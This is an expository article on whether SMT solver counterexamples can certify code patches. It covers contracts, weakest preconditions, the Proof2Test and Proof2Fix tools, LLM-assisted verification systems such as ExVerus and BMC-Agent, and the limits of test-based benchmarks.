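# Can SMT counterexamples certify patches written by AI code models?

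## Contracts, provers and patches

Program verification means showing that a program does what its specification requires. In its most demanding form, a tool called a prover, such as AutoProof, Dafny or Verus, turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver decides whether any choice of values can make a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data true. If the code is wrong, the solver can often produce a counterexample, which is a set of values on which the code goes wrong.

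Large language models now also write and edit programs, and they regularly produce patches, which are changes to existing code meant to remove a fault. Can a solver's output certify such a patch, meaning prove that it satisfies its formal specification? And how much is that proof worth when nobody has written down everything the program should do?

### What a contract contains

The formal specification of a routine (a named piece of code that other code calls) is called a contract, by analogy with business. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses the example of a Paris courier. The customer must pay 100 francs and supply a parcel of at most five kilograms, the courier must deliver it within four hours, and neither owes the other anything more. For a routine, the precondition is what the caller must make true before the call, and the postcondition is what the routine must make true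 by the time it returns. A call that breaks the precondition is therefore a bug in the caller, while a broken postcondition after a valid call is a bug in the routine.

Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, use a routine that finds the largest element of an array of integers. A correct version, in simplified notation:

```
max (a)
  require   a has at least one element
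  result := a[1];  i := 2
  while i <= count(a)
     invariant  2 <= i <= count(a) + 1, and
                result is the largest of a[1] .. a[i-1]
     if a[i] > result then result := a[i]
     i := i + 1
  ensure    no element of a exceeds result
            some element of a equals result
```

The "require" line is the precondition. An empty array has no largest element, so callers must handle that case. The two "ensure" lines together form the postcondition. Without the second, a routine that always returned the largest integer the machine can store would satisfy the contract. Such a contract is too weak, because it admits wrong behaviour, and partial, because it constrains only some of the intended behaviour. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, warn that verification results are only as trustworthy as the specification behind them.

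The loop also needs an annotation, because it may run twice or two million times and a prover cannot follow every possible run separately. This annotation, a loop invariant, is a property that holds just before the first pass and that every pass preserves, so it still holds when the loop stops. In max, the invariant is that the result is the largest element examined so far and i is at most count(a) + 1. Before the first pass, i is 2 and the result is a[1], the only element examined. Each pass examines one more element and keeps the larger value. When the loop stops, i exceeds count(a), so it must equal count(a) + 1, which means every element has been examined and the postcondition holds. To show that the loop stops, the programmer adds a variant, a whole number that never goes below zero and shrinks on every pass. In max, the variant can be the number of elements still to examine.

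Eiffel, the language of AutoProof, groups routines and the data they work on into classes, and a class can also have an invariant. If arrays belong to a class whose invariant is that the count is never negative, max can rely on it without repeating it. Meyer's example is a class of tree nodes whose invariant is that if a node has a left child, that child's parent is the node itself. The invariant must hold once an object has been created, and every routine open to outside callers must preserve it, though it may be temporarily false while a routine runs.

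### From contract to formula

The usual notation for "this code satisfies this contract" is the Hoare triple {P} b {Q}, where P is the precondition, b the body of the routine and Q the postcondition. It means that if P is true before b starts, Q is true when b finishes. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the triple with the braces placed differently, and that version does not guarantee that b finishes.

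Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, closed that gap and, more usefully for tools, turned the triple into something one can calculate. The weakest precondition wp(b, Q) is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which b is certain to terminate with Q true. It is "weakest" because it excludes none of them.

For an assignment the calculation is a substitution. Q is true after x := E exactly when Q, with E written in place of x, was true before. Dijkstra's example is a program that should set m to the larger of two numbers x and y, so that Q reads

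(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y.

Suppose the whole program is the single assignment m := x. Writing x for m in Q gives

(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y.

Every part except the last is true for all values of x and y, so wp(m := x, Q) simplifies to x ≥ y. The assignment computes the maximum exactly when x is at least as large as y.

For a sequence of instructions, the same calculation starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For a conditional, it treats each branch under that branch's own condition. Mechanical substitution is not enough for loops, which also need an invariant and a variant. Dijkstra thought that finding these took "invention", and provers generally need them to be written in the program text.

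With the weakest precondition in hand, the condition for a correct routine is short:

P ⇒ wp(b, Q)

In words, every state that the precondition allows is a state from which the body is sure to deliver the postcondition.

### What the solver returns

That condition must hold for every possible starting state, but a solver looks for one assignment of values, so the prover sends it the negation, P and not wp(b, Q). Values that make the negation true describe a starting state that satisfies the precondition P but from which the code b is not guaranteed to establish the postcondition Q. According to *The AutoProof Verifier* (Furia, Poskitt and Tschannen, 2015), AutoProof encodes the Eiffel program in an intermediate language called Boogie, and the Boogie verifier then generates the formulas and submits them to a solver called Z3.

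For the earlier program m := x with no precondition, the negation is x < y. The solver finds values such as x = 0 and y = 1, for which the program wrongly sets m to 0. A correct patch sets m to x if x ≥ y and to y otherwise. The patched program's weakest precondition is true in every state, so no values satisfy the negation and the proof is complete. An easier way to get a proof is to leave the faulty assignment alone and add the precondition x ≥ y. The negation becomes "x ≥ y and x < y", which no values satisfy, so the prover accepts the program, even though callers can use it only when they already know that x is the maximum.

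SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the language that tools use to communicate with solvers, defines the three answers a solver can return. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that the solver has found a model, which is a set of values that makes the formula true. The prover treats this model as a counterexample. If the formula describes the program exactly, as in the two-number example, running the code on those values breaks the contract. If a loop invariant omits a fact the proof needs, the values may describe a state that the program never reaches, so a tool or a person still has to check them.

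"Unsat" is a much stronger result because it means the solver has established that no model exists, which lets the prover discharge one proof obligation. A routine usually has several obligations (the postcondition, each invariant, the precondition of every routine it calls), and the proof is complete when the prover has discharged them all.

"Unknown" means that the search was inconclusive. The solver may have run out of time or memory, or its method may be incomplete for that kind of formula. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial page for cvc5, another widely used solver, gives quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") as a typical cause. The postcondition of max contains one of each. A solver may still print values after "unknown", but these can at best suggest a possible counterexample, because the standard requires printed values to satisfy the formula only after "sat".

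### Refuting and certifying

A program is correct only if it works for all permitted inputs, so one genuine counterexample proves it incorrect. Removing a counterexample, or even a thousand, does not show that the program works for the other inputs. For example, someone could "repair" m := x by adding a special case that sets m to 1 when x = 0 and y = 1. This removes the counterexample, but the program still gives the wrong answer when x = 2 and y = 3.

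A patch is certified by a proof that no counterexample exists, not by a counterexample or by a search that failed to find one. People in the field often put this more loosely; Huang and colleagues write that a proof succeeds if the prover cannot produce a counterexample. That is fine as shorthand for "unsat", but wrong for a solver that timed out, which also produced no counterexample.

A failed proof does not refute anything without a confirmed counterexample. Furia and colleagues point out that AutoProof can fail either because the code and the contract disagree or because the code is correct but the prover needs more annotations to finish. It can be hard to tell which from the error message alone.

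### Passing tests

Most projects instead accept a patch because it passes their tests. In 1969 Hoare described how a programmer tries a program on particular cases, changes it when the results are wrong, and after a reasonable variety of successes believes that it will always work. The standard way of scoring code models is a stricter version of this. SWE-bench, a benchmark that many later ones imitate, uses real issue reports from open-source projects, each paired with the change that resolved it. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), SWE-bench includes a task only if the project's tests failed before that change and passed after it. A model's patch succeeds if it passes tests that the model has not seen.

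Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A pair of 64-bit integers can take 2^128 values, and a test suite samples only a handful of them. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attached formal contracts to 500 SWE-bench tasks and found that about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples.

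A failed test refutes a program as firmly as a solver's counterexample does, and it is easier to read. A test also runs the actual program on an actual machine, whereas a proof depends on assumptions, including that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. And many properties people care about, such as speed, are hard to put in a contract. But a completed proof settles whether code meets its contract on every permitted input, within the limits of the theory and the tools. On that question, Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, fairly calls what tests provide "partial hints".

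### From an issue to a patch

A code model usually starts from an issue, a bug report or request that a user has written in ordinary language. It works as an agent that can run commands and see the results. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) lists the steps as interpreting the problem, finding the relevant files, working out the cause, and making a small edit that removes the bug without breaking anything else. In the runs that *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) analyses, the model had up to 100 steps of shell commands and file edits inside an isolated container. The output is a list of changed lines, and no part of the procedure requires a contract.

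An issue report is a poor substitute for a contract. Suppose a user reports that max returns 0 for an array holding 0 and 1. The report is accurate and useful, but it doesn't specify what max should do with an empty array. Returning zero, raising an error and forbidding the call are all reasonable, and each belongs to a different contract. Human programmers fill such gaps from habit and common sense. Meyer observes that requirements have always relied on this, with people writing down enough for developers to get started and trusting them with the rest. When the text goes to a code model instead, the model has to make those choices, possibly without anyone noticing.

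Task descriptions can be underspecified even when they are written carefully. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the task descriptions from scratch and reviewed them. The audit called a requirement ambiguous if the description did not state it and most of the models that had passed the task skipped it. By that measure, 29 of the 113 tasks were underspecified. In one, the description left unclear what a true-or-false flag means when automatic scrolling is off, which one more sentence would have fixed.

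Hidden tests can also require things that the issue never mentions. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examined 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In 66 of them, the tests and the reference patch (the human-written change that resolved the issue) shared at least one new name that an agent could not have recovered from the issue alone. One task asks for locale detection in Ansible, a tool for automating system administration. Its tests import a function called get_best_parsable_locale from a specific new file, so a correct implementation under any other name fails. Such tests are too strong because they rule out correct behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding underspecified prompts and overly restrictive tests in it.

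The problem remains with a prover, because somebody still has to write the contract, often working mainly from the same incomplete issue. Hoare held that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that proof can establish this if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. Ma and colleagues had to derive their contracts from issues, tests and reference patches, and they accept that no formal guarantee covers that step.

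## How a failed proof produces a counterexample

Suppose max has the full contract given above, but its code contains a one-line mistake. The loop should stop when i exceeds count(a), but it stops as soon as i >= count(a). AutoProof reports "Postcondition is_max may be violated", where is_max labels the clause that no element exceeds the result. Huang and colleagues, who use this faulty version as their running example, note that this message is of little help because it identifies the clause but not the cause of the failure.

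The solver produces more information than the error message contains. When the loop ends, the prover can assume the invariant (the result is the largest of a[1] to a[i-1]) and the exit condition. The faulty exit condition lets the loop stop when i equals count(a), where the invariant covers every element except the last. The last element can therefore be larger than the result, so the negated formula is satisfiable and Z3 returns a model. That model must still be turned back into something a programmer can run.

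### From solver model to runnable test

The model describes the formulas that Boogie generated, not the Eiffel program. In those formulas, objects sit in a mathematical "heap" and fields are things to look up in it. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2022), in *Improving Counterexample Quality from Failed Program Verification*, print an excerpt of the model for max. With shortened names it reads:

```
Heap        -> v26
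a           -> v18
sequence    -> v9
Select      (v26, v18, v9)   -> v38
Seq#Length  v38              -> 11800
Seq#Item    (v38, 11799)     -> 0
            (v38, 11800)     -> 5
```

The v-numbers are arbitrary labels, much like memory addresses. Select looks up a field of an object in a given heap, so the fourth line means that the contents of array a in the starting heap are the sequence v38. That sequence has 11,800 elements, and the last two are 0 and 5. A whole model is much longer than this. In *A failed proof can yield a useful test*, Huang and Meyer (2022) collected models of 572 to 1,405 lines from nine small classes.

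If a routine changes objects, the model contains one heap per program state and amounts to a trace of the failing run. Huang and Meyer's example is a bank account whose withdraw routine adds the amount instead of subtracting it. In the first heap, the balance is 10, the credit limit is -20 and the amount to withdraw is 1. In the second, the balance is 11, but the postcondition requires 9.

The tool Proof2Test needs only the first of those states. It gets the names and types of the arguments and fields from the Boogie program, looks up their starting values in the model, and writes an Eiffel test that creates an account, sets its balance and limit, and calls withdraw with 1. AutoTest, the testing tool for Eiffel, runs the test and evaluates every contract clause along the way. If a clause fails, the programmer can step through the run in an ordinary debugger and keep the test to catch the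 bug if it returns.

The labels also show when two names refer to the same object. For a routine that transfers money between accounts, Z3 gave the sender and the receiver the same label, so the generated test transfers 1 from an account to itself. The balance goes from -2 to -3 and back to -2, which breaks the clause requiring it to fall by 1. A human tester could easily overlook that case. Huang and Meyer fix the problem with a precondition that the two accounts differ.

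### Making the numbers small

An array of 11,800 elements is a valid counterexample to max, but stepping through it is tedious. Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore add a minimization step that reuses the prover. To shrink an integer x, the tool adds a temporary precondition 0 ≤ x < m, for some bound m below the current value, and runs the proof again. If the proof still fails in the same way, the solver has supplied a smaller counterexample. If the failure disappears, the bound was too tight. The tool tries zero first and then does a binary search. It shrinks negative numbers towards zero in the same way, and for an array it minimizes the length before the elements.

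For max, we can work out by hand where this process ends. The precondition excludes length 0. At length 1 the faulty code is correct, because a[1] is the only element. So the length is 2, a[1] can be 0, and a[2] must be larger, which makes it 1.

On this array, the routine sets the result to a[1], which is 0, and i to 2. Since count(a) is also 2, the exit condition already holds, so the loop body never runs and the routine returns 0 without examining the last element. Changing >= to > in the exit condition adds the missing pass.

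Minimization reduced integer values by more than 80% on average for seven of the nine programs in the 2022 experiments, and usually took about four extra prover runs per integer or fewer. In their later review, Huang and colleagues add that 108 of 125 minimized values lay between -2 and 2, and 58 of those were zero. Values that stay large tend to be close to constants in the program. This may be why the average reduction was only 48% for a heater controller and under 1% for a lamp with a dimmer. If a fault shows up only near a threshold, the counterexample has to stay near it too.

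The review describes an evaluation of Proof2Test on 20 Eiffel programs, in which the process took less than half a second on average. Huang and Meyer's article reports 49 faulty versions of nine classes, each 27 to 131 lines long. They made each version by injecting one error into a correct program, such as a swapped operator, a deleted statement or a missing contract clause. Of the 49 generated tests, 37 failed when run and 12 passed. The programs are small and their faults artificial, and the experiment did not measure whether programmers repair code faster with the tests. It does show that generating tests from models works and takes very little time. A follow-up tool, Proof2Fix, uses the same counterexamples to propose repairs.

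### When a counterexample misleads

A proof can fail for reasons other than faulty code, so the 12 tests could pass even though the solver had found values that broke the contract in each case.

Sometimes the contract is wrong. The account class has a deposit routine that adds the amount to the balance. Its postcondition requires the balance to increase, and it has no precondition. The solver's counterexample deposits -5 into an account holding 38, and the test fails, even though the line of code is what one would expect. Huang and Meyer suggest requiring a non-negative amount, but a deposit of zero would still break the postcondition because it leaves the balance unchanged. Whether the precondition should forbid a deposit of zero or the postcondition should allow it depends on what the bank wants, and the solver has no information about that.

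A loop invariant can also be too weak. Take the correct version of max and delete half of its invariant, so that it still guarantees that no examined element exceeds the result but no longer that some examined element equals it. The invariant and the exit condition then allow this state:

a = [-1, -1], i = 3, result = 0

No element exceeds 0, so the weakened invariant holds. No element equals 0 either, so the second clause of the postcondition fails and the solver reports a counterexample. But no run of max can reach this state, because on the array [-1, -1] the result starts at -1 and stays there. A counterexample that describes something the program cannot do is called spurious. The program is correct, so the fix is to restore the missing half of the invariant rather than change the code in response to the counterexample.

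Proof2Test keeps the counterexample's starting array but discards its made-up values of i and result, so the code computes them itself when the test runs. Because the test passes, the programmer knows to check the annotations first.

The same thing happens with calls, because a prover checks one routine at a time. When it verifies a routine that calls another, it uses the called routine's contract, not its body. In Huang and Meyer's account class, transfer calls deposit, and deposit guarantees only that the balance goes up. Under that contract, a deposit of 6 could raise the balance by 1 or by 1,000, so the prover cannot prove that the receiving account gains exactly 6. When the test runs, the real deposit adds 6 and every clause holds. A more precise postcondition for deposit would allow the proof to succeed.

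Huang and Meyer attribute all 12 passing tests to incomplete specifications like these. They treat a passing test as a useful sign that a contract or an invariant needs improvement. That is reasonable, but the same routine may have both a weak invariant and a real bug that shows up on another input.

A failing test also calls for a little caution, because Proof2Test sets an object's fields directly, bypassing the class's own routines. If the class invariant is too weak, the test may start from an object that no sequence of ordinary calls could create. The code then violates its contract as written, but no user would see the failure.

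The remaining cause is the solver itself. Huang and Meyer found that with AutoProof the cause is "almost always the programmer, not the tool". Other provers have had more trouble, above all with quantifiers. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to extract a counterexample from Verus, a prover for Rust, for another routine that finds a maximum. Verus produced a query of 7,083 lines, and Z3 returned "unknown" with a log of 3,130 lines. From that log, the researchers recovered by hand an array length of 1,681, a loop counter of 537 and almost no element values. The Verus developers have since decided to drop support for counterexamples because the values misled users.

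### Counterexamples from a model-written query

ExVerus, a system by Yang and colleagues, gets around this by building a separate Z3 query instead of using the prover's. It gives a language model the program, its annotations and the error message, and the model writes a short script that expresses the failing condition in Z3, using the program's own variable names. The script may also fix an arbitrary size at a small value, such as an array length of 2, so that a statement about "every element" becomes a statement about two elements and needs no quantifier. After each answer, the script excludes that answer and runs Z3 again, typically until it has ten.

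For the find-maximum routine, the script returned an array of two elements, both -1, with a current maximum of 0. This is essentially the spurious state described above, and a mistake in the invariant allows it. One clause should require that some examined element equals the maximum. As printed, it requires only an index j such that *if* j lies in the examined range, then element j equals the maximum. Any index outside the range makes that true, so the clause places no constraint on the maximum. A language model that ExVerus uses to classify errors correctly labeled the state unreachable and the invariants too weak, but it missed the mistake in the clause and described it as "a correct property of the intended algorithm".

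A model-written query can be wrong, so ExVerus checks its counterexamples where it can. For errors in loop invariants, it copies the loop body into a separate function, turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body, inserts the counterexample's values at the top, and submits the result to Verus. If Verus originally reported that one pass of the loop fails to preserve the invariant, the first set of assertions should hold and the second should fail. That result confirms that the values break the invariant, but not that a real run can reach them. ExVerus relies on the language model to judge whether one can. A wrong judgement does limited damage because ExVerus edits only the proof annotations and Verus has to accept the finished proof.

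With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus completed 88.4% of the 146 proofs in the VerusBench benchmark, compared with 83.6% for a simpler loop that fed Verus's error messages back to the same model. On 68 harder tasks adapted from the HumanEval programming benchmark, ExVerus completed 41.2% and the simpler loop 29.4%. Yang and colleagues also report much larger gains over AutoVerus, an earlier system, but part of that gap arises because AutoVerus's prompts were written for an older version of Verus.

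Counterexamples alone did not produce these gains. When Yang and colleagues gave them to Sonnet 4.5 without the validation step or the specialised repair prompts, it completed 84.9% of VerusBench and 29.4% of the HumanEval tasks, hardly better than with error messages. Supplying more counterexamples also made little difference. On 187 proofs with one damaged invariant each, ten counterexamples led to 106 repairs and one led to 100. Counterexamples were more useful for choosing between candidate repairs. In the same experiment, candidates that eliminated at least one validated counterexample passed Verus 64% of the time, compared with 39% for candidates that eliminated none.

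### Can the program get there?

In a large codebase without written contracts, spurious counterexamples can far outnumber the real ones. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, a system for this setting. Language models propose a contract for each function, and a bounded model checker looks for violations. The checker also relies on a solver, but it explores executions only up to a fixed number of steps. If it finds no violation, that result covers only those executions under a model-written contract, and is not a proof for all inputs.

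One example from BMC-Agent is a C function, read_u32, that reads four bytes starting at an address p. A language model proposes the precondition that p is not null. The checker then finds a non-null p with fewer than four readable bytes, so the function reads past the end of the buffer. No existing call triggers this, because every caller inside the program checks the length first. BMC-Agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the function passes. But code outside the program can also call the function and could still pass a short buffer, so whether the counterexample counts as real depends on who is allowed to call the function.

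BMC-Agent puts each counterexample through up to four checks. It first replaces the contracts of called functions with their real bodies and reruns the checker on the same inputs, which catches the kind of error seen in transfer and deposit. It then works up through the callers, checking at each call whether the caller could supply those values. Next, a language model writes a program that starts at the top of that chain of calls, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it to see whether the fault occurs. Finally, BMC-Agent uses fixed rules and a language model to check whether the situation could arise on a deployed system, which is meant to rule out cases such as impossible hardware states.

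When a counterexample fails these checks, BMC-Agent may tighten a contract to exclude it. This is risky because adding a precondition can remove any counterexample, just as the precondition x ≥ y "repaired" the faulty m := x. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check whether any known caller could violate the new precondition, and rejects the change if one could. It rejected 95 proposed tightenings in the run described next.

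Sun and colleagues applied BMC-Agent to 600 functions of VibeOS, a small operating system written with substantial help from language models. The checker produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. Of these, 161 distinct combinations of function and property reached the final audit, and 43 became bug reports. Manual review of the source code confirmed 21, so about half of the reports failed review even after this filtering. FM-Agent, a system that checks contracts by language-model reasoning, had a lower confirmation rate on the same code, with 20 of its 120 reports confirmed.

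The checks discard false alarms and also help the system find bugs. In a trial on 47 of the functions, the full system found 11 of the confirmed bugs. It found 7 without the compile-and-run step and only 1 without the final audit, which also supplies the information for correcting bad contracts. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, because Sun and colleagues counted only bugs that the full system had already found.

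Sun and colleagues also tested BMC-Agent on 29 Linux driver programs that each contain a reachable error. It found 18, whereas CBMC, the model checker it uses, found 10 on its own. Review of its reports on eleven other open-source projects confirmed 68 defects. Sun and colleagues also wrote and submitted 42 fixes for current Linux drivers based on its findings, and the kernel's maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026.

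## How counterexamples guide repair and the prover checks the result

Proof2Fix, the follow-up to Proof2Test, repairs programs without running them (Huang, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Execution-free program repair*). It collects several counterexamples to the same failure, looks for what they have in common, and uses that to build candidate repairs. The prover both finds the fault and checks the repair, so nobody has to write a test. The candidates come from fixed templates rather than a language model, which makes it easier to see how much the prover's check contributes.

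### A clock that reaches 24

The worked example is a class called CLOCK, whose invariant keeps hours between 0 and 23 and minutes between 0 and 59. In simplified notation, the routine that moves the clock to the next hour is:

```
increase_hours
  if hours = 24 then hours := 0
  else hours := hours + 1
  ensure  hours = (old hours + 1) mod 24
```

"Old hours" is the value before the call, and "mod 24" is the remainder after division by 24. The invariant rules out 24 as a starting value, so the first branch never runs. The routine is still correct for hours from 0 to 22. When hours starts at 23, the routine sets it to 24, but the postcondition requires 0.

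When the proof fails, Proof2Fix reruns the prover with different random seeds until it has ten counterexamples, a number the researchers chose by experiment. It passes them to Daikon, a tool that reports predicates (true-or-false conditions) that hold in every program state it is given. Daikon works from templates, such as "this variable equals a constant" or "this variable is a linear function of that one". Proof2Fix keeps only predicates about the starting state, because those describe the inputs that cause the failure, and also joins pairs of them with "or".

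Because increase_hours fails only when hours is 23, every counterexample has that value, and Daikon reports hours = 23. It can also report minutes >= 0, which holds in all ten counterexamples, but this doesn't help find the fault because it also holds for every valid clock.

Proof2Fix next needs something to do when the predicate holds. It treats the variables in the violated postcondition as suspects and tries simple instructions that change them. An integer e can become 0, 1, -1, -e, e + 1 or e - 1. A true-or-false variable can become true, false or its own opposite, and for an object Proof2Fix tries calls to the available routines. It then places the instruction and the predicate in a fix schema, a template for a common pattern of code. Here the useful pattern is "if the predicate holds, run the new instruction, otherwise run the old one". With hours = 23 as the predicate, only one of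 the six assignments to hours satisfies the postcondition:

```
if hours = 23 then hours := 0
else hours := hours + 1
```

Proof2Fix submits every candidate to AutoProof and keeps those that remove the original failure and introduce no new one. A candidate built on minutes >= 0 would set hours to 0 on every call, and AutoProof would reject it because the contract requires hours to go from 5 to 6. If all ten counterexamples happened to have minutes = 0, Daikon would report that too, but AutoProof would reject a code repair that applied only then, because it would still fail at 23:30. A bad guess wastes a prover run, but AutoProof will not accept a code change that violates the contract.

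CLOCK has a second fault in increase_minutes, which sets minutes back to 0 when it reaches 59 but doesn't advance the hour. The repair adds a call to increase_hours when minutes = 59. With both repairs, AutoProof verifies the two routines. The proof of increase_minutes assumes that increase_hours satisfies its contract, so it can't be relied on until that routine is repaired too.

### Changing the contract instead

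The contract itself may be wrong, so Proof2Fix can also change it in two ways, both using a predicate φ that the counterexamples share. It can add "not φ" to the precondition, so that callers may no longer use the inputs that fail. Or it can replace the failed clause ψ of the postcondition or class invariant with "not φ implies ψ", so that the clause no longer applies to those inputs.

Sometimes that is the right repair. A square-root routine for real numbers needs a precondition that its argument is not negative, and programmers do forget to write such preconditions. AutoFix is an older repair tool from the same research group. Its *Fixing the Specification* works through a less obvious case from the Eiffel library. The routine `duplicate` copies elements from a circular list. It starts by creating a new list with as much space as the old one, but `make`, the routine that creates lists,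 requires space for at least one element. Calling `duplicate` on an empty list therefore breaks `make`'s precondition. A repair could add a special case to `duplicate`, forbid calling it on an empty list, or let `make` create a list with no space. AutoFix ranks the change to `make` highest because it is the simplest, prevents similar bugs elsewhere, and requires no changes to existing callers.

*Automatic program repair by fixing contracts* (Pei, Furia and colleagues, 2014) tested a tool called SpeciFix on 44 bugs in data-structure libraries. Programmers judged its contract repairs fit to use for a quarter of the bugs, and in most of those cases they preferred changing the contract to changing the code.

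Adding a precondition is the easiest contract edit to make and the easiest to get wrong. Abreu, Macedo and Mendes, in *Exploring Automatic Specification Repair in Dafny Programs*, point out that adding one always removes the current failure but may break other calls to the routine. In their example, a remainder routine accepts any divisor except zero and calls a division routine whose contract requires a positive one. Forbidding negative divisors in the remainder routine would make the proof succeed. But the division code handles negative divisors correctly, so the better repair is to relax its precondition. Their tool can propose either change because it assumes that the code is correct. If the code were wrong, the tool would be changing the contract to match the bug.

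This can happen with the clock. Adding the precondition hours ≠ 23 to the original, faulty increase_hours makes the proof succeed, because the code was always correct for the other 23 values. The clock then satisfies its contract, but callers are not allowed to use increase_hours to advance it past 23.

Weakening the postcondition of increase_minutes is worse. The failing clause requires the hour to advance if minutes was 59. Proof2Fix's rule would make this clause apply only when minutes was not 59. The new clause could then never apply, because minutes would have to be both 59 and not 59, so any code would satisfy it. AutoProof would accept the original routine, and the clock would still go from 10:59 to 10:00.

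Any routine can pass the check if its specification is weak enough. If the precondition P is false in every state, P ⇒ wp(b, Q) holds whatever the body b does. If the postcondition Q is true in every state, b only has to finish.

Proof2Fix filters out candidates whose precondition no call can satisfy. Suppose it negates the predicate minutes >= 0 and proposes the precondition minutes < 0. This contradicts the class invariant, so no call on a valid clock can satisfy it, and the proof succeeds because there is nothing to check. Proof2Fix therefore inserts the instruction "check False", an assertion that no state satisfies, at the start of the body. The prover must report a failure there if the precondition permits any call, so Proof2Fix discards the candidate if it reports none.

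The filter checks only that at least one call is still possible. The precondition hours ≠ 23 passes, and so would one that permitted a single input. The empty postcondition for increase_minutes also passes, because it doesn't change the precondition. Proof2Fix cannot determine whether the code or the contract is wrong, so when it finds both kinds of repair, it offers both and lets the programmer choose.

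### Eighty failed proofs

Huang and colleagues evaluated Proof2Fix on 80 proof failures in 18 Eiffel classes totaling 1,137 lines. The programs came from the AutoProof tutorial, verification competitions, a collection of recursive programs and an old version of the Eiffel data-structure library. The researchers call a fix *valid* if the repaired program passes verification. A valid fix is *proper* if a manual check also finds that it does not distort the evident intent of the code.

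Proof2Fix found at least one valid fix for 66 of the failures (82.5%) and at least one proper fix for 30 (37.5%). It spent 70 seconds on a failure on average. For each of the 66, it generated an average of 124 candidates, of which about five were valid. The results by cause were:

| Cause of the failure | Failures | With a valid fix | With a proper fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expression in an assignment | 25 | 21 | 12 |
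| Wrong condition in an "if" | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Loop invariant, or postcondition of a called routine, too weak | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing instruction | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong algorithm | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Missing precondition | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong postcondition | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 66 | 30 |

(The separate counts for each class add up to 65 failures with a valid fix, one fewer than the total given.)

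For 66 failures, Proof2Fix produced at least one fix that the prover accepted. The human check approved at least one of these fixes for 30 failures and none for the other 36, which is more than half. Those 36 include all four failures for the lamp with a dimmer.

Proof2Fix does best with small mistakes in assignments and conditions, which account for 24 of the 30 successes. The clock's wrong "if" condition is typical. A simple predicate identifies exactly the failing inputs, and one simple instruction handles them. For the remaining 37 failures, Proof2Fix produced 28 valid fixes but only six proper ones, counting one per failure.

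Proof2Fix produced no proper fix for the ten failures caused by weak loop invariants or weak postconditions. Huang and colleagues explain that the counterexamples differ so much that Daikon finds little in common among them. A more basic obstacle is that Proof2Fix cannot make the natural repair, which is to strengthen the weak annotation, as with the bank's deposit routine. Its contract edits can only strengthen a precondition or weaken a failed clause, and neither supplies the missing fact. Similarly, Proof2Fix can add an exception to a wrong postcondition but cannot rewrite it, which may be why all four such failures had valid fixes but no proper ones.

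Edited contracts may not account for all of the 36. Huang and colleagues single out weakened postconditions as the most important way a valid fix changes a program's meaning. They also mention preconditions that exclude too much and implications whose exception covers every case. But one of their examples changes only code, by having a routine call itself to obtain its own postcondition. This passes because the prover trusts the contract of any routine that is called, even though the call may never return when the program runs.

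The published results do not count these kinds separately or divide the valid fixes into changes to code and changes to contracts, so we cannot work out how many of the 36, or of the 66, would disappear if Proof2Fix had to leave the contract alone. Whenever Daikon finds a predicate that covers all the failing inputs but not every input, a new precondition is enough to make the proof succeed. The 82.5% figure therefore partly measures how often such a predicate exists, and should not be read as the share of faults that Proof2Fix can repair in code. But contract edits cannot all be counted as failures, since six of the proof failures arose from a missing precondition, and adding one is the obvious repair.

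The most realistic part of the evaluation covers only five failures, which came from real bugs in earlier releases of the data-structure library. Where the old code no longer compiled, the researchers put the bugs back into current versions. Proof2Fix found valid fixes for four of the five and proper fixes for two. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are still small and that the repairs mostly involve variables of basic types such as integers.

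### The older approach: contracts and tests

Proof2Fix grew out of work on AutoFix, which used contracts to find faults but tests to check repairs. According to *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), a history of the group behind AutoFix, finding some fix is trivial because an extra "if" can return the expected answer in the failing case, so the aim was to find a good fix.

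*Automated Fixing of Programs with Contracts* (Pei, Furia and colleagues, 2014) describes the mature version of AutoFix. AutoTest generates random calls and treats any contract violation as a failure. AutoFix then uses Daikon to find predicates that hold in the failing runs but not in the passing ones. In the clock example, this comparison would eliminate minutes >= 0, whereas Proof2Fix has only failing runs and must rely on the prover to reject what Daikon gets wrong. AutoFix ranks the remaining predicates by how often they occur in failing runs, how close they are to the point of failure and how much they resemble the violated clause. It builds candidate fixes for the top 15 from four schemas much like those of Proof2Fix, and calls a candidate valid if it passes all the available tests for the routine.

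One of AutoFix's successful repairs was to move_item, a routine in a sorted-set class that moves an element to the left of a cursor. Take the list a, d, b, c with the cursor on the third element, b. Moving d to the left of b should change nothing, since it is already there. But the routine first removes d, which shifts b into second place, then returns the cursor to position 3, which now holds c, and inserts d before it. The result is a, b, d, c. AutoFix inserted three lines that reduce the saved position by one if the removed element was to the left of the cursor. This fix is correct, even in cases where the tests could not detect the bug because move_item has no postcondition. AutoTest had found the bug only because one extreme case breaks the precondition of another routine.

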